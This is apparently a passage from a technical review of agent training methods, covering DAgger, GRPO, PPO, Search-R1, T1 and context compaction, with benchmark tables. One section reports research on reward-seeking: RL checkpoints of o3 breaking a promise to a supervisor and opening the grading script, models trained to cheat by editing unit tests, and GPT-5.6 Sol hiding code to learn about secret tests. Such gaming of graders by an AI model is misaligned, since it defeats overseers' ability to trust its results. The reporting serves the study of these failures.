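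| Method | Who acts while collecting data | Text the student trains on | Weight of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher's steps | Equal |
| GRPO | Student | Student's steps | Reward compared with other attempts |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's steps | Teacher's probability relative to the student's |
| DAgger | Teacher and student | Teacher's steps | Equal |

### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

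The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved out of the 466 that the researchers could build. The other 34, all from the plotting library Matplotlib, failed to build on their machines.

| Training method | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

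Most of the improvement came from ordinary SFT, which doubled the 4B model's score and tripled the 8B model's. DAgger added another 4.4 points for the 4B model and 6.4 for the 8B model. Scores in this range have a standard error of about two points, so DAgger's 18-task lead over on-policy distillation on the 4B model could be luck. But the methods rank in the same order for both models, which makes the gain more believable.

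SFT also had less data to learn from, which could explain part of DAgger's lead. Li and colleagues ran the teacher once on each of the 2,338 training tasks and kept only the 684 runs whose patches passed the tests. DAgger's five rounds produced 2,560 runs, and they kept every run that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch was correct. They also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, testing the 4B model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. As the data grew, SFT's success rate peaked at 20% and slipped to 19%, while DAgger's rose to 26%.

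The GRPO result does not show how well RL works in general. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, which its original developers had chosen for their moderate difficulty, while the other methods used all 2,338. The base models also solved few tasks, so GRPO had little success to reinforce. RL has worked well with larger models and better infrastructure. For instance, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* a score of 81.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after RL on a Kimi K2.7 model, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K2.7 Code.

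All the scores in the table are far below those of current models. Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September, with 97.0%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. OpenAI had already dropped it in February, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and tasks that leaked into training data. The top scores may therefore partly reflect memorization, but the gap is too large for that to matter much here. In Vals AI's table, Qwen 3.8 27B, which is smaller than the teacher in the DAgger study, scores 86.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 88.8% for about one cent per task. A developer who wants a good coding agent has little reason to train a 4B model, but the differences between training methods may still hold for people who need a small one.

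### Measuring how far the student drifts

Li and colleagues then checked whether DAgger reduces covariate shift, as it should in theory. They had each 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks and measured the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at every token of the student's own transcripts. At a divergence of 0.10, the tokens the student writes are typically about 10% more probable under the student than under the teacher.

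SFT reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 later in training. With DAgger and the AggreVaTe version, the divergence stayed near 0.10, about 20% lower than SFT at the end. On-policy distillation reduced the divergence more slowly, and it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 training samples.

Covariate shift would produce this pattern, but so might a student that had memorised too much of a small dataset, because the divergence was measured only on transcripts that the student produced. Measuring it on the teacher's transcripts as well would separate the two explanations, since a rise there too would make memorisation the more likely cause.

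### How the runs failed

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave each failed run one main cause. Combining the published submission and success rates gives a simpler picture of what each method changed:

| 4B model | No patch submitted (%) | Wrong patch submitted (%) | Solved (%) | Solved per patch submitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.9 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 46.6 | 41.8 | 11.6 | 21.7 |
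| SFT | 2.4 | 74.7 | 22.9 | 23.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.5 | 75.1 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| DAgger | 2.1 | 70.6 | 27.3 | 27.9 |

The untrained 4B model failed to submit a patch in nearly half its runs. About half of those failed runs used up the 100-turn limit, and in 29% the transcript exceeded the 64,000-token context limit. After SFT or on-policy distillation, the model almost always submitted a patch, but its submitted patches were hardly more likely to be correct. Only DAgger clearly raised the share of submitted patches that were correct, although this comparison is rough because the untrained model may have submitted patches mainly for the easier tasks.

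DAgger's wrong patches were also less likely than SFT's to have syntax or runtime errors (15.9% against 20.3%). The AggreVaTe version was best at finding the right file, editing the wrong one in 15.7% of its wrong patches, against 19.7% for DAgger. Training on whole runs finished by the teacher may have helped it learn where to look.

Wrong patches account for about 330 of the 466 DAgger runs, while only about ten runs ended without a patch. Li and colleagues conclude that context length is the main remaining bottleneck because 57.5% of the runs without a patch ended in context overflow, but that is only about six runs. The percentages also look doubtful, since the SFT row assigns 0.5% of its runs without a patch to one cause, which is impossible if there were only eleven such runs. A larger context window or a better way of shortening transcripts would have directly prevented few of the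 failures, though long transcripts may also have contributed to some of the wrong patches.

### Corrections in the student's own words

In the original DAgger, the teacher supplies only an action. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, argue that this is not enough for a web agent, whose notes and plans stay in the transcript and guide its later steps. If the teacher corrects only a click, the faulty plan behind it remains. The labels in the coding study avoid part of this problem because they can include the teacher's reasoning as well as its tool call.

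With full labels, the student can spend much of its training learning the teacher's wording. Ishmam and Marino found that a frontier model's corrections contained text that the student was very unlikely to write, especially in the reasoning. The least likely tokens produce the largest updates in ordinary SFT, and the action that fixes the mistake makes up only a few percent of the loss.

In WebKD, a teacher model reads a student model's failed run, finds the first step that led to failure, and rewrites the run from there in the student's style, using the student's successful runs as examples. The training also gives more weight to reasoning that makes the correct action more likely. On TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, the students scored 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than students trained by cloning, RL or ordinary teacher edits.

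A trainer can also include mistakes in the recordings from the start. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated runs by executing chains of scientific tool calls. When a call failed, they kept the error message and followed it with a corrected call, so that the student could learn both. Their fine-tuned 8B model beat a prompted 235B model on their benchmark. The runs also taught the student which tools fit together, so the repaired calls may account for only part of the gain. Errors introduced this way may also differ from the ones a student will make.

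### What the teacher's help costs

DAgger needs more teacher time than the size of its dataset suggests, because the teacher has to process the student's long transcripts before it can suggest actions. Studies often count only the runs they keep for training. In the coding study, it took 2,338 teacher runs to produce the SFT dataset of 684 runs, and the other 71% were discarded.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, counts everything the teacher reads and writes, including text that the trainer later discards. When the teacher is a commercial model, the bill is

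$$C = p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{cache}}) + p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}$$

where each $N$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ a price per token. Output tokens typically cost four to five times as much as input tokens, while input that the provider has already processed costs about a tenth of the normal price.

The study compares two ways of collecting more training data for a student model that has already learned from some full demonstrations. The first is to collect more full demonstrations. The second is to let the student attempt tasks, pick a random turn in each run and have the teacher continue from there, for a few turns or until the end. The trainer then starts again from the original model and trains it on the demonstrations and continuations together, computing the loss only on the teacher's turns.

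The researchers tested this on three benchmarks. On HotpotQA a 3B student learned from a 235B teacher, and on ALFWorld a 0.5B student learned from an 8B one. TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks that tracks Terminal-Bench 2.0, had an 8B student and GLM-4.6 as the teacher. The table compares the shortest continuations that clearly beat the initial student, and at least matched the best student trained on demonstrations alone, with that best student:

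| Benchmark | Teacher turns per continuation | Gain in accuracy (points, with 95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Up to 2 | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20.4% |
| TB-Dev | Up to 3 | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | Until the end | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 4.9% |

The saving on TB-Dev was large because the alternative was training on up to 15,209 full demonstrations, whereas the student with continuations needed 1,520 demonstrations and 760 continuations of at most three turns. On ALFWorld the saving was small and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so continuations were about as good as more demonstrations.

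A few turns per continuation were usually better value than one. On TB-Dev, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than a single turn, for 11% more teacher cost. Caching makes the extra turns cheap. Suppose the teacher takes over a transcript of 10,000 tokens, writes 500 tokens per turn and gets 500 tokens back from each tool, with output at five times the input price. The first turn costs as much as 12,500 input tokens, because the provider processes the whole transcript at full price. The second costs only about 4,500, because most of its input is cached. Three turns therefore cost about 1.7 times as much as one.

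Letting the teacher run to the end added little on HotpotQA and TB-Dev. On ALFWorld, five-turn continuations used 22% fewer teacher tokens than full ones and scored 1.8 points lower, which is within the noise. Three-turn continuations scored 3.8 points lower, a drop larger than the noise.

Keeping only continuations that succeed makes the dataset smaller but doesn't reduce teacher cost, because the teacher has already generated the failures. Asking for help only when the student has failed reduced teacher cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, compared with continuing every run to the end. The HotpotQA student scored about half a point lower, but dropping everything after the teacher's third turn recovered most of the loss. The researchers suspect that long continuations are poor training data because they often show a teacher that is struggling.

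### Continuations against RL and on-policy distillation

The same study compares the cost of short continuations with that of RL. On HotpotQA, a student trained with one-turn continuations reached 50.4% accuracy for the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, or about $7. This includes the teacher's fees, converted at $20 per machine-hour. Starting from the same initial student, GRPO needed 1.67 hours (about $33) to pass that score and a variant called Dr. GRPO needed 2.09 hours (about $42), so RL cost four to six times as much.

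However, RL needs no teacher, which matters when no stronger model exists or when the stronger model's licence forbids training on its output. The comparison also stops at 50.4%. A student that copies its teacher may stop improving near the teacher's level, a limit RL doesn't have, so a trainer who wants the highest score could reach a different conclusion.

On-policy distillation did worse than continuations in a separate ALFWorld test, where the student had only half a billion parameters. Continuations of up to three turns raised the share of games the student won in houses it had not seen in training from 71.5% to 77.2%. This used 0.67 GPU-hours, including the extra demonstrations and the training. On-policy distillation reached 72.2% after 0.70 GPU-hours, and its best score was 72.9% in a run that used 9.9 GPU-hours. A stronger student may get more out of on-policy distillation, since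 in the coding study it did slightly better than SFT with the 4B student and 2.8 points better with the 8B one.

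## Search and terminal agents trained by reinforcement learning

GRPO barely improved the small coding agents, partly because they rarely solved a task. RL suited search agents better early on, because a program can check a short factual answer instantly and even an untrained model gets some answers right. Hu and colleagues date the wider shift to RL to 2024 and attribute it to the limits of fixed recordings, which often teach agents too little about exploring and recovering from errors.

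### One run of Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (*Search-R1*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine, without using recorded trajectories. The prompt instructs the model to reason first, then put any search query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. It contains no example of a search. The table shows the trained 7B model answering a question about the birthplace of the singer who launched a perfume called Curious. Runs during training take the same form.

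| Action | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Curious fragrance information" | Adds a passage that names Britney Spears |
| 2 | Search "Britney Spears birthplace" | Adds a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi |
| 3 | Search "McComb, Mississippi location" | Adds a passage about the city |
| 4 | Answer "McComb, Mississippi" | Compares it with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 |

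The harness stops the model whenever it finishes writing a search query or an answer. After a query, it adds the three best passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continues. If the model produces neither, the harness adds a prompt to rethink, which uses up one of the model's four actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for good queries. A model trained similarly but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé, answered "Houston" and received a reward of 0.

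### How one reward changes the weights

Jin and colleagues mainly used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an RL method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. For each run, PPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

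where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the transcript, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the run went than the critic expected. With the settings in *Search-R1* it comes to $A_t = R - V_t$, where $R$ is the final reward and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at that token. If the critic predicted 0.4, the advantage is +0.6 after a right answer and −0.4 after a wrong one.

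Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ keeps a few lucky runs from moving the model too far. If a token had a probability of 0.50, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.60 or decreases below 0.40. A small extra penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The mask $I_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved text. Without it, the successful run above would make the model more likely to write sentences from a Wikipedia article about Britney Spears, and a failed run would make it less likely to, neither of which has anything to do with searching well. Removing the mask lowered the 7B model's HotpotQA score from 43.3% to 32.5%. The 3B model also did better on average with the mask, although it scored slightly lower on two of the seven test sets.

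### Results against prompting and retrieval

The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Training took 500 steps with 512 runs in each, or about 256,000 runs, on one machine with eight H100 graphics cards. Jin and colleagues then tested the models on seven question sets, five of which they had not used in training. These are the exact-match scores for the 7B model:

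| Method | HotpotQA (%) | Average of seven sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 18.7 | 20.6 |
| One search before answering (RAG) | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| SFT | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| RL without search | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

The "RL without search" row reports a model trained with the same reward and questions as Search-R1 but without a search engine, the kind of control that FireAct lacked. It scored 19 points below Search-R1 on HotpotQA, so learning to phrase answers the way the benchmark expects explains only a small part of the gain.

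Jin and colleagues mention no search trajectories for the SFT baseline, so the model probably learned to answer from memory, and the table can't show whether RL beats SFT trained on good search runs. Their prompted baseline may also be weak. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen2.5-7B a similar search engine and up to three searches, and it averaged 29.9% on the same seven sets. The gain from RL is about 13 points over that baseline, compared with 22 over Jin and colleagues' baseline.

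The result also depended on the training algorithm and model size. With GRPO in place of PPO, the 7B model reached only 32.6% on HotpotQA, barely above the baseline of one plain search. GRPO learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed after many training steps. The 3B model gained less from RL than the 7B model, reaching at best 33.1% on HotpotQA, against 25.5% for the one-search baseline. The 7B model searched more often as training went on, so at least part of its improvement came from the extra searches.

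### Which search deserves the credit

The third search in the fragrance run was unnecessary because the second had already found the answer, though Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking its own conclusion. It still received the same reward as the two searches that mattered. A worse problem occurs when the model finds the right passage but misreads it, because training then discourages the good search too.

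The credit-assignment problem, working out which actions led to the final reward, gets harder as the run gets longer. A critic only partly solves it. The advantage $A_t = R - V_t$ includes the final reward $R$ at every token, so a good search followed by a wrong answer still gets a negative score.

One remedy is to reward each step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StepTool*, gave step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps the reward

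$$r_t = \begin{cases} \alpha\,S_t + C_t & \text{for } t < T \\ \text{whether the agent solved the task} & \text{for } t = T \end{cases}$$

where $S_t$ is 1 if the tool call worked, $C_t$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the step contributed to the final answer, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Simple rules checked the format of each call. GPT-4 then read the tool's reply, since a well-formed call can still fail, for example when the tool answers that the search parameter is empty. GPT-4 also scored the contributions and judged the final answer. The trained models solved more tasks than models trained with SFT or with other kinds of RL.

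The weakness is the judge, GPT-4. Its prompt contained the question, the steps and the final answer but no reference answer, so it had to rely on its own judgment. A model trained on its verdicts can learn to produce steps that GPT-4 rates as useful even when they aren't.

Several approaches have since replaced it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes critics that score whole turns, language models that judge each turn, and methods that derive turn rewards from the final outcome without a separate reward model. *VETTA* (2026) combines two estimates from one critic, one for each complete response and one for the tokens inside it. *TRACE* (2026) places rewards at the boundaries between tool calls.

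Wang and colleagues dispense with the judge and measure the evidence directly. After each search, they ask how probable the model finds the reference answer when it reads only the question and the documents found so far:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log \pi(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell})$$

Here $D$ is the set of documents and $y^*$ is the reference answer, which has $L$ tokens. The score $\Phi$ excludes the model's own thoughts because the model could otherwise raise it by writing down candidate answers. Each search earns credit for the change in $\Phi$ from just before it to the end of the run. Suppose that $\Phi$ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after a misleading second one and stays there after a third. The first search gets a credit of 1, the second gets a penalty of 3 and the third gets no credit.

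The trainer compares these figures with those of other attempts at the same question and adds a bonus or penalty of at most 0.2 to the usual GRPO score. A search that finds no new documents can't earn a bonus. When every attempt in a group fails, plain GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, but this method gave it something to learn from in over 97% of such groups. Averaged over the seven question sets, the method beat GRPO by 1.0 points with a 3B model and 4.8 points with a 7B model.

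The method needs a reference answer, which most office tasks lack, unlike search questions. Its tests also used small models. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), another method for step-level credit, was likewise tested on models of at most 7 billion parameters. It is unclear how much step-level credit would help a much larger model.

### T1: RL on long terminal tasks

The largest recent training run described in detail still gives a single reward per attempt at a task, but a finer-grained one. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. They started from a version already trained with SFT on terminal tasks.

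The training set holds 15,000 synthetic tasks that don't overlap with the benchmarks. Each has its own container, an instruction and a set of tests hidden from the agent, with a median of four tests per task. Most tasks were too hard for the model to finish at first, so a pass-or-fail reward would have been 0 nearly every time. Yang and colleagues instead set the reward to $P/20$, where $P$ is the number of tests passed. Passing 10 of 20 tests on a hard task gives a reward of 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one gives 0.1.

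They used PPO with one run per task, so the only baseline was the critic, which they had already trained on other terminal tasks. Each step launched 560 runs, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest, for a total of roughly 56,000 kept runs over 110 steps. At about 57 minutes per step, training took a little over four days. They don't report the number of GPUs.

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
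|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (% solved) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (% solved) | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average score) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL raised the number of solved tasks by 13, out of 89 in total. Repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint differ by about three tasks, so the gain is real. SFT had added only five, but RL started from the SFT model, which may have contributed to the larger gain.

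T1 beat GPT-5.4 by 64.0% to 54.8% when both ran in the harness T1 was trained in. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3%. Changing the harness therefore raised a frozen model's score by about 22 points, slightly more than SFT and RL together added to T1's base model.

### Fewer mistakes, better recovery or more steps

The clearest change in behaviour is that T1 works for longer, averaging 94 turns per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 compared with 32 for the SFT model. But on six tasks that it failed, T1 spent 164 to 473 turns before timing out, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent 6 to 40. Most of RL's gain came on medium tasks, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose from 30% to 33%.

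There is some evidence that T1 recovers better than the SFT model. One task requires an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray, which the usual download site no longer has. The SFT model identified the problem and noted that it should find another source, but it kept trying the same sites until error pages filled its context. T1 reached the same diagnosis, switched to a mirror site and finished in 65 turns. The two agents issued about the same number of commands, so persistence alone does not explain the difference.

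In the other published comparison, both agents wrote a correct program. T1 deleted its compiled test file, but the SFT model left its own behind and failed a check that the folder held only one file. Yang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate what RL changed, so the examples don't show how often T1 recovers from mistakes. T1 also had a limit of 500 turns in both examples, compared with 100 for the SFT model. Nobody measured the error rate per step, so it is unknown whether T1 makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

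### What went wrong in training

Yang and colleagues report that an earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards reached 47.2%, less than SFT alone. That run also used different tasks, started from the base model and had an untrained critic, so the comparison doesn't prove that the finer reward made the difference. They also tried GRPO, which scored 51.7% at steps 10 and 20 with no upward trend, while PPO had reached 56.2% by step 10. The gap is only four tasks, but GRPO has another disadvantage on long tasks, because it must attempt each one several times and wait for the slowest attempt.

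Another problem was that one program generates the runs and a different one updates the weights. Tiny numerical differences between them can change which parts of the model process a token, and the update may then adjust parameters that weren't used to generate it. Yang and colleagues recorded which parts processed each token during the run and reused those choices in training. They also trained on the exact tokens the model had produced, because converting the transcript to text and back can split words differently.

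Cancelling the slowest runs saves time but drops many of the hardest tasks. In one step it removed 48 of 561 runs. A fault in summarising long transcripts spoiled another training campaign. In experiments with a 27B model, the agent's runs kept getting longer because a reward for each test passed encouraged it to continue.

### Learning to please the grader

That 27B agent was responding to what the reward measured rather than what its builders wanted. The problem is more serious when a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

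Their test separates the two by changing what the model believes:

1. They write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers measure how often each uses the style in question.

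The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. Swapping the preferences matters because a model given only the graders' preference for a style might infer that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from one RL run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

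They also tested honesty, with documents that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
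|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any documents.

This evidence comes from only one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But a separate test supports the link with training. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had used RL on coding tasks to produce two models that cheat by editing the unit tests. The grader gap was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

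### Training on automatic checks

A builder can't tell from a high score on the training check whether the agent serves the user. The builder needs other evidence, such as results on checks that training never used and human review of a sample of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as after release.

The check also needs protection. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints sometimes looked for the grading script and opened it. T1's tests run inside the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. Yang and colleagues relied on a language model to reject tasks beforehand if they had leaked tests, shortcuts or tests too weak to confirm the goal. They list read-only test files and checksums as next steps, and a builder can add both before training starts.

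Even a pass earned without cheating may reflect what the grader rewards. T1 deleted a file that the user's own example command creates. This may be good housekeeping, or it may be a habit that helps pass tests but doesn't matter to users.

Prompting a frozen model doesn't prevent cheating, because its developer has usually already trained it with RL. In METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness.

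## Long searches and the context window

After RL, T1 averaged 94 turns per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At 1,500 tokens per turn, a run that long would overflow a 128,000-token context window. Once the transcript no longer fits, the harness has to remove something before the model can take another step. A model's accuracy also tends to fall as its context grows, well before the window is full, which researchers call context rot. The usual treatment for both problems is compaction, which replaces part of the transcript with a summary. The summary can leave out something the agent needs later, so the agent's performance depends a lot on when it compacts and what it keeps.

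### How many turns fit

Suppose the window holds $W$ tokens, the instructions and tool descriptions take $P$, the exemplars take $E$, and each turn adds $r$ tokens of thought, tool call and result. The number of turns that fit is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{W - P - E}{r} \right\rfloor$$

A 128,000-token window fits 84 turns if the prompt takes 2,000 tokens and each turn takes 1,500. Adding 10,000 tokens of exemplars reduces that to 77.

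| Window (tokens) | Turns without exemplars | Turns with 10,000 tokens of exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 84 | 77 |
| 32,000 | 20 | 13 |
| 8,192 | 4 | Prompt does not fit |
| 4,096 | 1 | Prompt does not fit |

Fine-tuning that makes the exemplars unnecessary therefore frees room for about seven more turns at any window size, which is a small gain at 128,000 tokens and a large one at 32,000. The 32,000-token row also applies to models with much larger windows if their harness compacts at that point, because the exemplars stay in the prompt after every compaction.

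Most agent runs never fill the context window. *ReFold* (Su, Tian et al., 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot traffic which found that only 7.8% of agent sessions triggered compaction, but that those sessions used 44.2% of all tokens.

Small windows were a serious problem for early fine-tuned agents. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, tested ToolLLaMA, a 7B LLaMA model fine-tuned to call web services, with two limits on the length of its input. They compared each step with a reference run and counted how often the model called a tool that did not exist:

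| 7B model | Input limit (tokens) | Actions matching the reference (%) | Invented tool names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 4,096 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| ToolLLaMA | 8,192 | 47.6 | 4.0 |
| Shen and colleagues' own single model | 4,096 | 53.3 | 2.3 |

Their main proposal splits the work among three fine-tuned models, and they credit this split for the good results at 4,096 tokens. But their single fine-tuned model also coped at 4,096, so the short window can't be the only reason that ToolLLaMA failed. ToolLLaMA may have depended on longer inputs because it was trained on them.

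### Giving up with room to spare

Windows of 200,000 tokens have made the soft limit more important. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three sets of hard research questions. One set was a sample of 100 questions from BrowseComp, which requires long searches of the live web. Each run could take up to 100 turns. A judge model sorted the runs by how they ended and agreed with human labels on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

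| Model, on BrowseComp | Correct (%) | Wrong but confident (%) | Wrong and unsure (%) | Gave up (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 | 0 |

No run here hit the turn limit or the context limit, the two outcomes counted as "no answer". Yet between 45% and 58% of runs ended with the agent giving up or returning a low-confidence wrong answer. Xia and colleagues call these inconclusive search failures.

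In one such run, the question asked who in 2005 governed a state that shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in the country and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent named the governor of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska borders no other US state and does not share its bird. The right answer was the governor of an Indian state.

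Hard questions tend to produce long runs, so a lower success rate in long runs doesn't prove that length causes failure. To check whether difficulty explained the failures, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times. Failed runs often ended inconclusively, even on questions that the same model usually solved. A judge model also marked every step at which the agent seemed stuck. Among runs with a similar share of stuck steps, the longer ones generally ended inconclusively more often. Runs with more stuck steps also generally ended inconclusively more often than other runs of similar length.

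These comparisons are still correlations, because the agent decides how long each run lasts. *Sculptor* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) controls length better with a synthetic benchmark that repeatedly updates the values of 46 keys and then asks for the latest ones. As the amount of outdated text grew, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.1% with 4 updates per key (about 1,000 tokens) to 84.8% with 32 and 69.6% with 256 (about 64,000 tokens), though the question stayed the same. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, and a list of updates is much simpler than a search, but long transcripts also contain a lot of outdated text.

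Xia and colleagues prompted two of the models to keep searching, up to twice per run, when a search ended inconclusively. This barely reduced inconclusive failures on BrowseComp, where the rate fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5.

### Compaction at a fixed threshold

In the simplest form of compaction, the harness waits until the transcript reaches a set length and asks the model to summarise it. It then restarts the loop from the question and the summary. Xia and colleagues tried three thresholds with Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp:

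| Compaction threshold | Tool calls per run | Correct (%) | Inconclusive failure (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0 |
| 64,000 tokens | 41.7 | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| 48,000 tokens | 50.6 | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 57.7 | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 |

This is the study's best evidence that the accumulated text causes early quitting, because the researchers changed the context directly. Compaction at 32,000 tokens nearly eliminated inconclusive failures, which fell by 51 points. About 12 of those points became correct answers, but 38 became runs that ended without an answer. The three thresholds gave almost the same accuracy, so compacting earlier mostly made the agent search for longer.

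What triggered a summary also made little difference. Xia and colleagues tried summarising every ten turns, or whenever at least half of the last ten turns looked stuck, and both did about as well as summarising at a token threshold. Deleting old tool results did nearly as well as summarising them, scoring 44.6% with Qwen3.5.

Their other remedy is to run the agent eight times on each question without altering its context. A judge model discards the runs in which the agent ended unsure or gave up, and a vote among the remaining answers decides the final one. Discarding those runs raised the accuracy of the vote from 52.7% to 62.3% for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. Eight runs take about 174 tool calls, three times as many as a single run with compaction at 32,000 tokens.

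The agent loses whatever the summary omits unless it finds it again. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures this loss by taking long runs that had succeeded, compacting them partway and letting the agent continue. Claude Opus 5 finished 68.5% of the tasks, the best result among twelve frontier models, which averaged 56.7%. Some of these runs might have failed on a second attempt even without compaction, so the loss due to the summaries is probably smaller than these figures imply.

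A badly timed summary can also undo correct work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tracked a 4B model's answers to competition maths problems across 12 summaries. The answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Summarising at fixed intervals scored 41.4%. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was already right would have scored 52.9%, although a real agent cannot know when its answer is right.

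### Compaction the agent decides on

Li, Zhang and colleagues let the model choose the moment. Their system, SelfCompact, works as follows:

1. After a set number of tool calls, the harness adds a short checklist to the end of the transcript.
2. The model decides whether to compact, quoting evidence from the transcript. The checklist favours compaction when a sub-task is finished or the search is converging on an answer, and advises against it when the model is in the middle of a derivation or stuck.
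3. If the model decides to compact, it writes a summary and the harness restarts from the question and the summary. Otherwise the harness deletes the checklist and the run continues.

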